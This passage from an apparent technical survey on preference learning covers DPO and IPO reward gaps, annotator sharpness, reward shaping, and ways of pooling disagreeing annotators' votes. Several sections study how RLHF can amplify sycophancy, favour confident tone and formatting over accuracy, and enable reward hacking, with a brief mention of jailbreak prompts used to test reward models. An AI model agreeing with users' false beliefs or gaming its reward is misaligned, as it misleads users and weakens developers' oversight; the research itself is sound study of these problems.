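| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

DPO's collapse at the smaller β shows that the KL penalty can fail badly. But the same β gives the chi-squared method a stronger penalty, and that method also stayed closer to the reference policy. It is fairer to compare the methods at their best settings, where the difference of 0.7 points is well within the margin of error. The chi-squared penalty makes training much less sensitive to a poor choice of β, but these results don't show that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

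Fisch and colleagues get a similar result with a different method. They first train an ordinary reward model, then fit the policy's implicit reward gaps to that model's gaps by squared error, so every target is finite. They tested this on summaries labeled by a reward model that they treated as ground truth, and varied how often the longer summary was preferred in the training data. When the longer summary was preferred half the time or less, every version that learned from reward models outperformed both DPO and IPO. The best version was usually the one that used five reward models with different length biases.

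On ordinary dialogue data, the benefit nearly disappeared. The version with five reward models beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. Finite targets should have helped more if infinite gaps were seriously harming normal DPO runs. IPO's poor results on the summaries also suggest that a bounded gap is not enough when the labels favor the wrong feature.

A bounded gap doesn't guarantee variety either. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one, so no gap exceeds 1. As β falls, the ideal policy drops the invalid answers and keeps the valid ones in their original proportions. A network that can't represent that mixture may instead produce only a few valid answers, or just one, because a narrow policy is easy to learn and earns nearly the full reward.

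### Where the compared responses come from

IPO's reward for a response is its average win rate against the responses the developers sampled, so the gap between two responses depends on what else is in the sample. Suppose 51% of annotators prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C and 99% prefer B to C. If the three appear equally often, A's average win rate is 0.51 and B's is 0.66, so B gets the higher reward although a majority prefers A to B. If the sample contained only A and B, A would get the higher reward.

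Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that this problem can arise with any fixed sampling distribution. For each distribution, there are preferences for which IPO fails to give the top rank to a response that beats every other one. IPO preserves the order if preferences grow steadily stronger along a single ranking, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

Even then, sampling affects the size of the gaps. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, A beats a weak response C 99% of the time, and B beats C 98% of the time. If all three appear equally often, A's reward exceeds B's by 0.14. If C makes up only a tenth of the sample and A and B share the rest equally, the gap grows to 0.18. A and B both beat C almost every time, so comparisons with C do little to separate them. Chen and colleagues prove, for a broader class of preferences, that sampling more of the better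 responses widens the gaps between them.

This can reinforce itself when developers train in rounds and collect new comparisons from the latest policy. If each round also uses that policy as its new reference, the shifts accumulate. With fixed rewards, n rounds at a penalty of β have the same effect as one round at β/n. Ten rounds at β = 1 multiply the odds of a response with a 60% win rate by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, the same factor as in the first table for β = 0.1. Chen and colleagues show that even with IPO's bounded gap, repeated rounds lead the policy to give only the top response when annotators' preferences follow one ranking closely enough. Keeping part of the original reference policy prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still come close if the penalty is weak and most comparisons come from its own responses.

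They checked these predictions on 4,924 sets of four responses from HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in the same series. They converted annotators' scores into win rates and calculated the policy after each round. Variety fell to almost nothing as the penalty weakened or the reference policy followed the latest model more closely. In 118 other sets, where the preferences ran in a cycle, stronger updates tended to make the policy swing between responses instead of settling. Because these calculations used four fixed responses, they show how repeated updates behave in principle, but not how quickly a language model trained this way would lose variety.

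## Whether optimization favours features that are easy to agree on

A policy changes most where the reward gaps are largest. If those gaps depend on how easily people can judge a difference as well as on how much it matters, training will mostly reinforce what annotators notice at a glance. The typo and drug dose examples illustrate this for single pairs. A broader hypothesis is that it also happens across a dataset, to whole features of responses such as formatting and accuracy.

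### Value times sharpness

Suppose that an improvement in feature j is worth vⱼ to every annotator, and that people judge that feature with sharpness κⱼ. When two responses differ only in this feature, the better one wins with probability σ(κⱼvⱼ). If the log-odds from several features add up, a perfectly trained Bradley-Terry model learns

r = Σ κⱼ vⱼ fⱼ,

where fⱼ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The learned weight of a feature is therefore its value times the sharpness with which people judge it.

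If formatting has a value of 1 and a κ of 3, and accuracy has a value of 2 and a κ of 0.5, their weights are 3 and 1. The reward model then counts formatting three times as much as accuracy, although every annotator cares twice as much about accuracy as about formatting.

Suppose a reference policy formats half its answers well and gets half its answers right, with formatting and correctness independent, and we optimize it with β = 1. The second row below shows a policy trained on the true values, scaled so that it uses the same total KL divergence.

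| Weights (formatting, accuracy) | Well formatted | Accurate | Average value gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1, as learned | 95% | 73% | 0.91 |
| 1.3 and 2.6, in proportion to value | 79% | 93% | 1.15 |

With the learned weights, 82% of the divergence goes on formatting.

The loss depends on the two features competing for a limited amount of divergence. With β at 0.1, both policies would format nearly every answer well and get nearly every answer right, so the wrong weights would hardly matter. They would still matter on a prompt where the policy has to choose between a well-formatted wrong answer and a plain correct one. The learned reward is 2 higher for the wrong answer, and a lower β makes the policy favor it more strongly. Features also compete when one is harder to learn. A network can learn to use headings and lists quickly, but rewarding accuracy won't give it facts it doesn't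 have.

Adding the log-odds is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that annotators either notice a factual error or miss it completely. If 46% notice it and the rest guess, the accurate answer wins 73% of the time when nothing else differs, as before. Now suppose the wrong answer has better formatting. If those who notice the error choose the accurate answer and the others go by formatting, the accurate answer wins 49% of the time, while the additive formula predicts 12%. So the formula could greatly exaggerate the damage on pairs where formatting and accuracy conflict.

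### When the reward model predicts votes correctly

In the worked example, the reward model correctly predicts that 95% of people will choose the well-formatted answer, so more votes of the same kind would leave its weights essentially unchanged. In ordinary reward-model error, by contrast, the model favors a feature that people don't choose, and better data can correct the error.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give a way to tell the two apart. They had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite them again without it, so that both versions showed the effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four open reward models.

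The reward models ranked more than half the pairs testing jargon and vagueness differently from the majority, which is ordinary error. On pairs testing structure, such as numbered lists, their rankings differed only about 15% of the time, and they scored the structured version higher about as often as people preferred it.

The researchers retrained the model with added pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature always lost. The model's disagreement with people fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure. The model had already been predicting people's choices about structure well, so penalizing structure made its predictions worse. Comparing the model with human votes won't reveal whether lists get more weight than they deserve.

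### Length and formatting

Length is easy to see, and it seems to influence people more than they say. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people stated their priorities in a survey and also rated responses. Length, which the survey hadn't asked about, was the feature most strongly associated with their ratings.

The association is still modest. The model that wrote the response and the response's position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding length and the other features that the survey left out raised this to 23.1%. Length mattered more when the prompt was longer. This suggests that people partly reward the extra content that a long request calls for, so some of the weight on length may be justified.

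*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found even weaker effects in the preference data it examined. Length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence on their own, and chosen responses averaged 956 characters, compared with 940 for rejected ones. Length may matter more among the pairs that differ most in length, but such close averages make it unlikely that annotators simply pick the longer answer.

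The tilt is clearer for formatting. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when the other was unstructured. That majority corresponds to a reward gap of 0.64, but people still chose the unstructured response in more than a third of these pairs.

A feature can be easy to judge without being easy to agree on, which is a problem for the hypothesis. Length and format are among the most common causes of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' contested pairs. Suppose that 70% of annotators value lists at +1 and 30% at −1, all with a sharpness κ of 3. Every annotator has a clear preference about lists, but the win rate is only 68% and the reward gap is 0.76. Sharper judgement can't raise the gap above log(7/3), or 0.85. Accuracy has low sharpness, but everyone wants it, so it keeps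 its weight of 1 and now counts for more than formatting.

High sharpness therefore inflates a weight only when people also want the same thing. The features most likely to benefit are uncontroversial and immediately visible, such as correct spelling or answering the question at all. With formatting, optimization may instead impose the majority's taste. The minority might find that just as unwelcome, but making the judgement easier wouldn't correct it.

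### Confident tone

The closest evidence for value times sharpness comes from an older paper, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, while a second group gave each text an overall score. Agreement on the errors, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals to answer. The researchers estimated that refusals lowered the overall score the most, and factual errors much less.

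The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but so do other explanations. A refusal leaves the user with nothing, so people may rightly consider it worse than a factual slip. The analysis also relied on crowdworkers to mark the errors. If they marked factual mistakes unreliably, the estimated effect of those mistakes will shrink, even if the people giving overall scores cared about them a great deal.

A second experiment varied tone directly, using hidden instructions to tell language models to answer either cautiously or with authority. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger when the text sounded assertive. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. A confident tone may therefore both win votes directly and make people worse at judging accuracy. The formula treats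 each κ as fixed, so it leaves out the effect on accuracy judgments.

It is less certain how far training exploits this. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, since the two models differ in many other ways. They also take the comparison as a sign that quality can improve without a more assertive tone.

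### Agreement with the user

Agreeing with the user conflicts with accuracy whenever the user is wrong. An annotator can see immediately whether a response agrees with the user, but may have to look up whether the user is right. Annotators who disagree about politics might also all prefer responses that support whatever the user has just said, so agreeing with the user could win votes consistently even where no political position does.

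Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases agreement with false beliefs. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing responses, and m₀ the same average over its correcting ones. Training to the ideal solution multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. When β is large, so that training changes little, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on which group has the higher average reward. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes exactly, the difference between the two average rewards is the average log-odds that annotators choose an agreeing response over a correcting one.

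Agreement can win most comparisons without making that average positive. Suppose nine tenths of the agreeing responses are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the rest are absurd and win 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds are −0.09, because people reject the absurd responses reliably. Very light training would therefore reduce agreement slightly. But with β at 1, m₁/m₀ is 1.35, and a policy that initially agreed half the time will agree 57% of the time, because stronger optimization drops the absurd responses and keeps the tactful ones. In this example, features that are easy to judge protect against sycophancy only while optimization is light.

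To measure the tilt, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with open reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As the number of responses to choose from grew, picking the highest-scoring one produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the others.

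The reward models favored correction on most prompts, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for agreement. The two groups of responses also came from different instructions, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may reflect an encouraging style. Nobody voted on these responses, so the experiment can't show whether the reward models correctly predicted people's preferences.

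In Bharadwaj and colleagues' data, people chose the flattering response about half the time. Reward models favored it at a similar rate but disagreed with people on about 40% of individual pairs, compared with the 50% expected from two independent coin tosses. Much of the problem with flattery may therefore be ordinary error. AI judges chose the flattering response more often, 75–85% of the time, so replacing people with them could increase sycophancy.

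#### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. When m₁ is larger than m₀, the penalty is

λ = β log(m₁/m₀),

and otherwise it is zero. In the example above, λ is 0.30, and it brings the rate of agreement back from 57% to 50%. They prove that the result is the closest policy, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary training would produce, among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy. The penalty leaves the relative odds of any two agreeing responses unchanged, and likewise for any two corrections.

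They haven't tested this penalty, though they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy. Using the penalty requires a program that recognizes agreement and a way to know which of the user's beliefs are false. A policy could learn to agree in ways the program misses, for example by framing the facts selectively. The penalty also only prevents an increase in agreement with false claims, so if the reference policy agrees with half of them, the trained policy will too.

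### Separating easy judgement from taste

To test the hypothesis, researchers could make a feature easier to judge without changing the responses. They could show annotators pairs that differ only in accuracy, and give half the annotators a note that points out the error and cites a source. Suppose the accurate response wins 73% of the time without the note. If annotators value accuracy at 2 and κ is 0.5, a note that raises κ to 3 would increase the win rate to 99.8%. If they already notice the error but care little about it, the note should change almost nothing.

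A similar note about formatting should have little effect, because everyone can already see the formatting. Asking the same people to judge again would show whether those who reject lists do so consistently. After reading the note, annotators should also say how much each difference is worth to them.

The note itself might suggest that the difference is important. Some notes should therefore point out trivial differences, such as the use of a synonym, to measure how much attention alone changes the votes. Researchers could then train one reward model on votes cast with the notes and another on votes cast without them, and optimize a policy against each to the same KL divergence. The difference in accuracy between the two policies would show how much a lack of sharpness reduces accuracy.

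### Limiting the pay-off from large gaps

Developers can also transform the rewards so that a response gains little from extending a lead that is already large. This is a form of reward shaping, which means changing the reward before reinforcement learning uses it. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the reward r with

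log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward of a reasonably good reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the logarithm of the predicted win rate against that response. If two responses beat it 99% and 99.9% of the time, the raw rewards make the policy's odds favor the second by an extra factor of 10 with β at 1. The transformed rewards reduce that factor to 1.01. Well below the reference, the transform is almost a straight line, so poor responses still have plenty to gain.

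*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the win rate itself as the reward, computed as σ(r − r_ref) averaged over several responses from the starting model. This reward lies between 0 and 1 and is close to IPO's average win rate.

Applied to the formatting example, with a well-formatted wrong answer as the reference response, the two methods give:

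| Response | True value | Raw reward | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, wrong | 0 | 0 | −3.05 | 0.05 |
| Plain, accurate | 2 | 1 | −2.13 | 0.12 |
| Formatted, wrong | 1 | 3 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| Formatted, accurate | 3 | 4 | −0.31 | 0.73 |

The formatted wrong answer still beats the plain accurate one under both transforms, because a transform that always rises with the reward can't reverse a ranking within a prompt. The reward for making a formatted answer accurate also shrinks, from 1 to 0.38 or 0.23 depending on the transform. If a policy learns formatting first, it therefore gains less reward for learning accuracy later.

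Transforming each feature separately would work better. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues do this with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, adding the two transformed rewards so that an excellent score on one can't make up for a poor score on the other. If one response beats its reference 90% of the time on both counts, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other, their raw totals are practically equal, but after the transform the balanced response gets 1.8 times the odds. In the formatting example, with a plain wrong answer as the reference response, separate transforms reduce formatting's advantage over accuracy from 3:1 to about 1.7:1. The true ratio of their values is still 1:2, however, and developers would need separate votes on accuracy and formatting.

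Policies trained with the log-sigmoid transform beat those trained on raw rewards at every distance from the reference policy. Encouragingly, they also made less use of two visible shortcuts: lists, which make responses look helpful, and suggestions to consult a professional, which make them look harmless. The reference response has to suit each prompt. Using a reward of zero as the reference for every prompt made results worse, as expected when the zero point is arbitrary.

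Fu and colleagues compared several methods on a 2-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. An AI judge compared the results with the starting model, adjusting for length:

| Reward | Win rate | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 |

These figures come from the end of one pass over the data, after training on the raw reward had collapsed. Fu and colleagues report that the sigmoid improves the best checkpoint only a little, and mainly makes it less important to stop training at the right moment. A stronger KL penalty also raised the win rate with the raw reward. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, an algorithm that doesn't train a separate network to predict future rewards. They conclude that much of the gain comes from keeping that network stable.

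Bounded rewards therefore seem to help mainly with unstable training and reward-model error, since very high scores are the least trustworthy. They help less when a reward model predicts votes correctly but weights formatting three times as heavily as accuracy, because the bounded reward still comes from the same votes.

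## How contested value questions are weighted

Reshaping the reward can't settle what a model should do when annotators want different things. Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. Response A argues that it isn't, and response B sets out both sides without choosing. If annotators split evenly and developers train on the vote shares, the target reward gap is zero, and training leaves the odds of A over B unchanged from the reference policy. If the reference policy gives A 80% of the time, the trained policy does too, whatever the KL penalty β. The model still favors A, even though the annotators as a group didn't, because of the text it learned to predict and the example answers it learned to imitate.

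Merging the votes into one label causes the opposite problem. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer A, the reference policy gives A 20% of the time, and β is 0.1. The ideal policy gives A 65% of the time if trained on vote shares, but 92% of the time if trained on majority labels from panels of five. With a large enough panel, the labels for a 55% majority look just like those for a unanimous choice.

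### A small election

A third response, C, argues that eating meat is wrong. Of 100 annotators, 60 rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A therefore beats both B and C by 60 to 40, while B beats C by 100 to 0.

A majority prefers A to both B and C. But if every pair appears equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives B a reward 0.31 higher than A's, and A a reward 1.24 higher than C's. It predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

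This follows from a general result that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning*. When a reward model pools the choices of people who disagree, it ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average win rate against the alternatives. The scores here are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C.

Training converges when changing any one reward no longer lowers the loss. For each response, this happens when its predicted win rates against the others add up to the same total as its actual win rates. B's actual total is 0.4 + 1, or 1.4, and the fitted model predicts 0.58 + 0.82, which is also 1.4. Raising a response's reward always raises its predicted total, so the response with the larger actual total must get the larger reward. The argument requires every pair to be equally common and the model to be free to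 give each response any reward.

IPO uses average win rates by design, whereas Bradley-Terry training produces the same ranking without anyone having chosen it as a voting rule. The rule isn't obviously bad here, since B is nobody's last choice and many developers would want a balanced answer to this question. But as with IPO, the winner depends on which other responses are in the data. Without C, A would lead by 0.41.

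Annotators can also change the winner by misreporting their preferences. If just over 20 of A's 60 supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, A would overtake B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators generally have an incentive to do this. Hired annotators seldom know which responses are competing or have much reason to care which one wins, so the risk is probably greater when developers train on feedback from the public.

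The Borda order can also differ from the order of average value, even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average value in every pair. Suppose 60% of annotators value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, the other 40% value them at 0, 2 and 1, and everyone always chooses the response they value more. The averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4, and the majority preferences match that order, but the Bradley-Terry model puts B first because each annotator contributes only a response's position in his or her own ranking. A's supporters would have the same influence if they valued A at 1.1 instead of 10.

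The reward order matches the order of average value if disagreement shifts the value of each response by an independent random amount, drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. This assumption describes careless reading reasonably well but moral disagreement poorly, because someone who likes the case for eating meat will probably dislike the case against it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms students who need the money.

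Pooling can also combine judgments made under different instructions. In one half of an Anthropic dataset, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the full dataset, then tested them on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness alone. The pooled model did so 25% of the time, which was a result of combining the data and not a trade-off that anyone had chosen.

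### How much average value can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly pooled choices can serve people on average. In their model, each annotator gives every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, with the same choice sharpness κ for everyone. For a given population, they divide the highest average value that any allowed policy could reach by the average value of the policy the method produces. The method's distortion is the worst case of this ratio over all possible populations.

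Suppose κ is 5, and a fifth of annotators value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The average value is 0.2 for A and 0.08 for each of the others. Yet A wins only 50.1% of its comparisons, and a slightly smaller minority would make this exactly 50%. If each annotator judges only one pair, the comparisons then can't distinguish A from the other responses, and with many responses a method will almost certainly miss it. The resulting policy has about 40% of the average value it could have had.

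The logistic curve causes this loss because it flattens out. Members of the minority care ten times as much as members of the majority, but they move A's win rate only four times as far from one half, by 0.493 compared with 0.122. If win rates rose in a straight line with value, they would reveal the average. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) · (1 + e^−κ) / (1 − e^−κ),

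which is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and κ. When annotators each judge several pairs, the bound still applies to a wide class of methods, including standard preference training.

| κ | Chance of choosing the best response over the worst | Unavoidable distortion | Upper bound for standard training, no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
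| 4.60 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable annotators make the worst case worse, because their choices reveal less about how much they care.

The last column is the square of the one before it. It applies to RLHF and DPO when the policy is not kept near its reference and so always gives the response with the highest reward. For large κ, the true worst case for these methods is at least about κ. With a limit on the KL divergence, the worst case can grow exponentially in κ.

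For example, suppose κ is 5, 97% of annotators value responses X, Y and Z at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 3% value Y at 1 and the rest at 0. Z appears in the comparisons about 150 times as often as X or Y. X beats Z 3.2% of the time, and Y beats Z 3.6% of the time because of the 3% who favour Y. The reward model is trained on little besides these comparisons, so it scores Y above X, although 71% of annotators would choose X over Y. If the reference policy almost never gives Z, the KL limit keeps Z rare, and training moves the policy towards Y. The average value is then 0.03, whereas X would have given 0.19.

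The example requires a response that is very common in the training data but that the reference policy almost never produces. Developers who reuse comparisons of other models' responses create a milder version of this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself. They also show that the distortion has no upper limit at any κ if developers choose which responses to pair instead of drawing each one independently.

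### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single reward with a game between two policies. Each policy's payoff is how often annotators prefer its response minus how often they prefer its opponent's. The goal is a policy that no other policy within the KL limit can beat on average. Without a KL limit, this is a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable factor, however developers draw the pairs and wherever they set the KL limit. The proof needs only two facts. First, the Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against the best allowed policy, because nothing within the limit beats it. Second, straight lines bound the logistic curve, so that

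win rate − ½ ≤ κ · (¼ · average value of the Nash policy − s · average value of the best policy),

where s is the curve's average slope between 0 and κ. The left side is at least zero, so the best policy's average value can't be more than 1/(4s) times that of the Nash policy, and 1/(4s) is the unavoidable factor. In the example with X, Y and Z, Nash learning compares X with Y directly, because those are the responses that the allowed policies actually give.

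These are worst cases, and they don't show that Nash learning gives people better answers on ordinary data. The analysis treats one prompt at a time and assumes the policy can learn any mixture of responses. The ratio also depends on where zero is set. If every response in the first example were worth 1 more to everyone, the choices and the size of the loss would stay the same, but the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.1.

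Nash learning also gives minorities no special protection. In the meat election, it would always choose A, because A beats both alternatives. In the earlier example of a mild majority and a strong minority, it would choose the response with the lower average value, just as the plain loss does. The averages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are 0.21 and 0.30. Their ratio is 1.4, and the guarantee at that κ allows a ratio of 5. Nash learning also doesn't resolve an even split, because every payoff is zero and the version with a KL penalty therefore returns the reference policy.

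### Five ways to handle disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how keeping or removing raters' disagreement affects a model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate an uncensored 7-billion-parameter model's responses to prompts about gender. Each of the 1,761 prompt-response items got about three toxicity ratings on a five-point scale. Across toxicity and four other qualities, people gave the same item different ratings 85% of the time.

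The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each version with DPO. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The average changes from the untrained models were:

| Treatment of ratings | Change in toxicity | Labels available |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average the ratings, then round | −0.229 | 1,761 |
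| Majority vote | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 | about 260 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, but dataset size could also explain the results at the two ends of the table. The first method has about three times as many labels as the middle three, and the unanimous set has about 260 ratings, roughly a twentieth as many as the full set. The figure of 260 assumes that people disagreed about toxicity as often as they did overall. The experiment did not include a control trained on 260 randomly chosen ratings, which would have shown how much of the unanimous set's poor result comes from its size.

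Dataset size can't so easily explain why averaging beats majority voting, since both leave one label per item. The number of DPO pairs may still have differed, because a pair needs one response rated higher than the other, and the paper doesn't report those numbers. The way majority voting handles ties may also explain the gap. When three people choose from five possible ratings, all three will often differ, and majority voting then picks one of their ratings at random. That would explain why it did hardly better than using one person's rating. Averaging reduces noise by using all three ratings.

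Averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, even though it also erases disagreement by turning a 1 and a 5 into a 3. The experiment therefore gives good reason not to discard ratings, but little reason to think that preserving dissent caused the improvement. Lower toxicity, as judged by one AI model, also doesn't show that the people who disagreed got answers they would accept.

Who did the rating also mattered, though less than how disagreement between raters was handled. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's, while the difference between keeping every rating and majority voting was 0.084.

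### Votes, intensity and minorities

Behind these technical choices are different views of what a fair answer would be. Suppose annotators compare two responses, with positive numbers for those who prefer A and negative ones for those who prefer B. Three simple rules can disagree:

| Annotators | Count votes | Weigh intensity | Avoid the largest individual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% at +5, 45% at −5 | A | A | tie |
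| 70% at +3, 30% at −10 | A | B | B |
| 99% at +1, 1% at −50 | A | A | B |

Counting votes gives everyone the same influence and is hard to manipulate when there are only two responses. But a majority with little at stake can overrule people with a great deal at stake, as in the Pell Grant example. Weighing intensity corrects this, but it requires people to report intensity honestly. Suppose the minority's true position in the second row is −3. A should then win with an average of +1.2. The minority reverses the result by claiming −10, and any claim below −7 would do the same.

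Rescaling each annotator's payments, as Whitfill and Slocum do, doesn't stop someone from exaggerating only on the question she wants to win. A rule that avoids the largest loss is even easier to exploit, because a single extreme claim can decide the outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and some people do feel strongly about denying others ordinary information or respect. The strength of people's preferences therefore can't be the only consideration, even when they report it sincerely.

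#### Why annotators' judgements count

The right rule also depends on why developers ask annotators at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles.

One approach uses annotators to extend the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. InstructGPT's developers, for example, wrote that they were aligning the model with their own preferences. Under this approach, disagreement among annotators is mostly error, so it makes sense to merge their votes, and developers may overrule any annotator who misjudges what the developers prefer.

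In the second, annotators provide evidence. If the question has a correct answer and each annotator independently finds it 60% of the time, the majority of 101 annotators will be right about 98% of the time. A merged label is then better than a vote share of 60%. But if each annotator is right only 40% of the time, as might happen with an error that takes expertise to notice, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Coyne treats evidence about a community's views differently. If developers want to know what people find offensive, they are trying to learn the spread of opinion, which a merged label hides.

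In the third role, annotators have authority, like a small legislature whose decisions bind the developers. Coyne argues that this requires a random or representative group and the developers' consent. Majority rule is a natural starting point, but it is easier to accept when people who lose one vote can expect to win others, which may not be the case in preference training. A religious minority could lose on questions about family, food, medicine and death, and a single policy would then apply the majority's views on all of them to its members. Coyne notes that the second and third roles may justify giving such groups extra weight. One method he discusses, jury learning, lets developers choose which groups decide and in what proportions.

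Developers often mix the roles. An annotator told only to make sure responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, her own view or the community's. Some apparent disagreement about values may therefore come from annotators answering different questions. Coyne also describes a problem of responsibility, in which a company could present a model's values as the public's choice after removing the annotators who disagreed with its staff.

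He proposes separating the qualities that annotators judge and using a suitable process for each. Experts could judge a drug dose, a representative sample could judge what is offensive, and the developers could decide company style. This seems better than any single rule for merging votes. But it wouldn't settle how to combine the judgements when the most accurate answer is also the most offensive, and someone still has to decide which group judges each question.

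### People with no settled view

All of these rules assume that annotators have preferences to combine, which Ghafouri and colleagues doubt. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, which found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion.

They separate this from two other problems. First, an annotator may form a preference on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. If she chooses A in 75% of contexts, it is defensible to treat that as a weak preference in training. Second, she may have a stable preference but read the question differently from her colleagues, taking "helpful" to mean informative when they take it to mean comforting. Repeating the question won't expose that misunderstanding, because she will answer consistently.

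An even split in votes on eating meat could come from two committed camps or from people who had never thought about it. A model that gives only one side's answer fails half the people in the first case and perhaps nobody in the second. An "I don't know" button would help distinguish the two cases, since Ghafouri and colleagues report that adding one to surveys dramatically changes the distribution of answers.

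*Reward Gaps in Preference Learning* suggests excluding or giving less weight to answers that carry no preference. This needs care on value questions, because someone torn between two serious considerations may answer differently on different days, and her uncertainty may be more thoughtful than another annotator's consistency. Removing inconsistent annotators can also reverse the majority's verdict, so the choice of filter partly decides whose values count.

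### Choosing the least disputed answer

Another 2026 proposal leaves training alone and acts when the model answers. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, have a model write several candidate responses, estimate how people's ratings of each would vary, and choose one that few people would dislike. Their main rule picks the response with the highest value of

V = −(1/θ) · log(average of e^(−θR)),

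where R is a person's rating and θ sets how much the lowest ratings count. If four people rate one response 10, 10, 10 and 2, its average is 8. With θ at 0.1, V is 7.3, which still beats a response that everyone rates 7. With θ at 1, V drops to 3.4, and the response that everyone rates 7 wins.

A variant called DARC-ε first finds the candidates whose V is within a small distance of the best, then picks the one with the least variation. On a general set of test questions, its average human score was 8.08, compared with 7.56 for choosing the candidate with the highest average reward. On the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement, the scores were 8.34 and 7.62, and DARC-ε won 51 comparisons, tied 45 and lost 4. On the 20% with the least disagreement, it won 11, tied 80 and lost 9.

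These results are encouraging, and the gains appear where the method should help. But some of the gains may come from avoiding the reward model's mistakes rather than from respecting disagreement. Zou and colleagues usually estimate disagreement without asking people, by rewording a response several times and measuring how much a reward model's score changes. A score that changes with the wording also suggests that the reward model is unreliable. The estimate does track human disagreement, with a rank correlation of 0.65, which falls to 0.41 after accounting for average reward and length. When Zou and colleagues applied DARC-ε to a model trained with robust DPO, people's ratings varied less but the average score stayed about the same, at 8.15 compared with 8.17.

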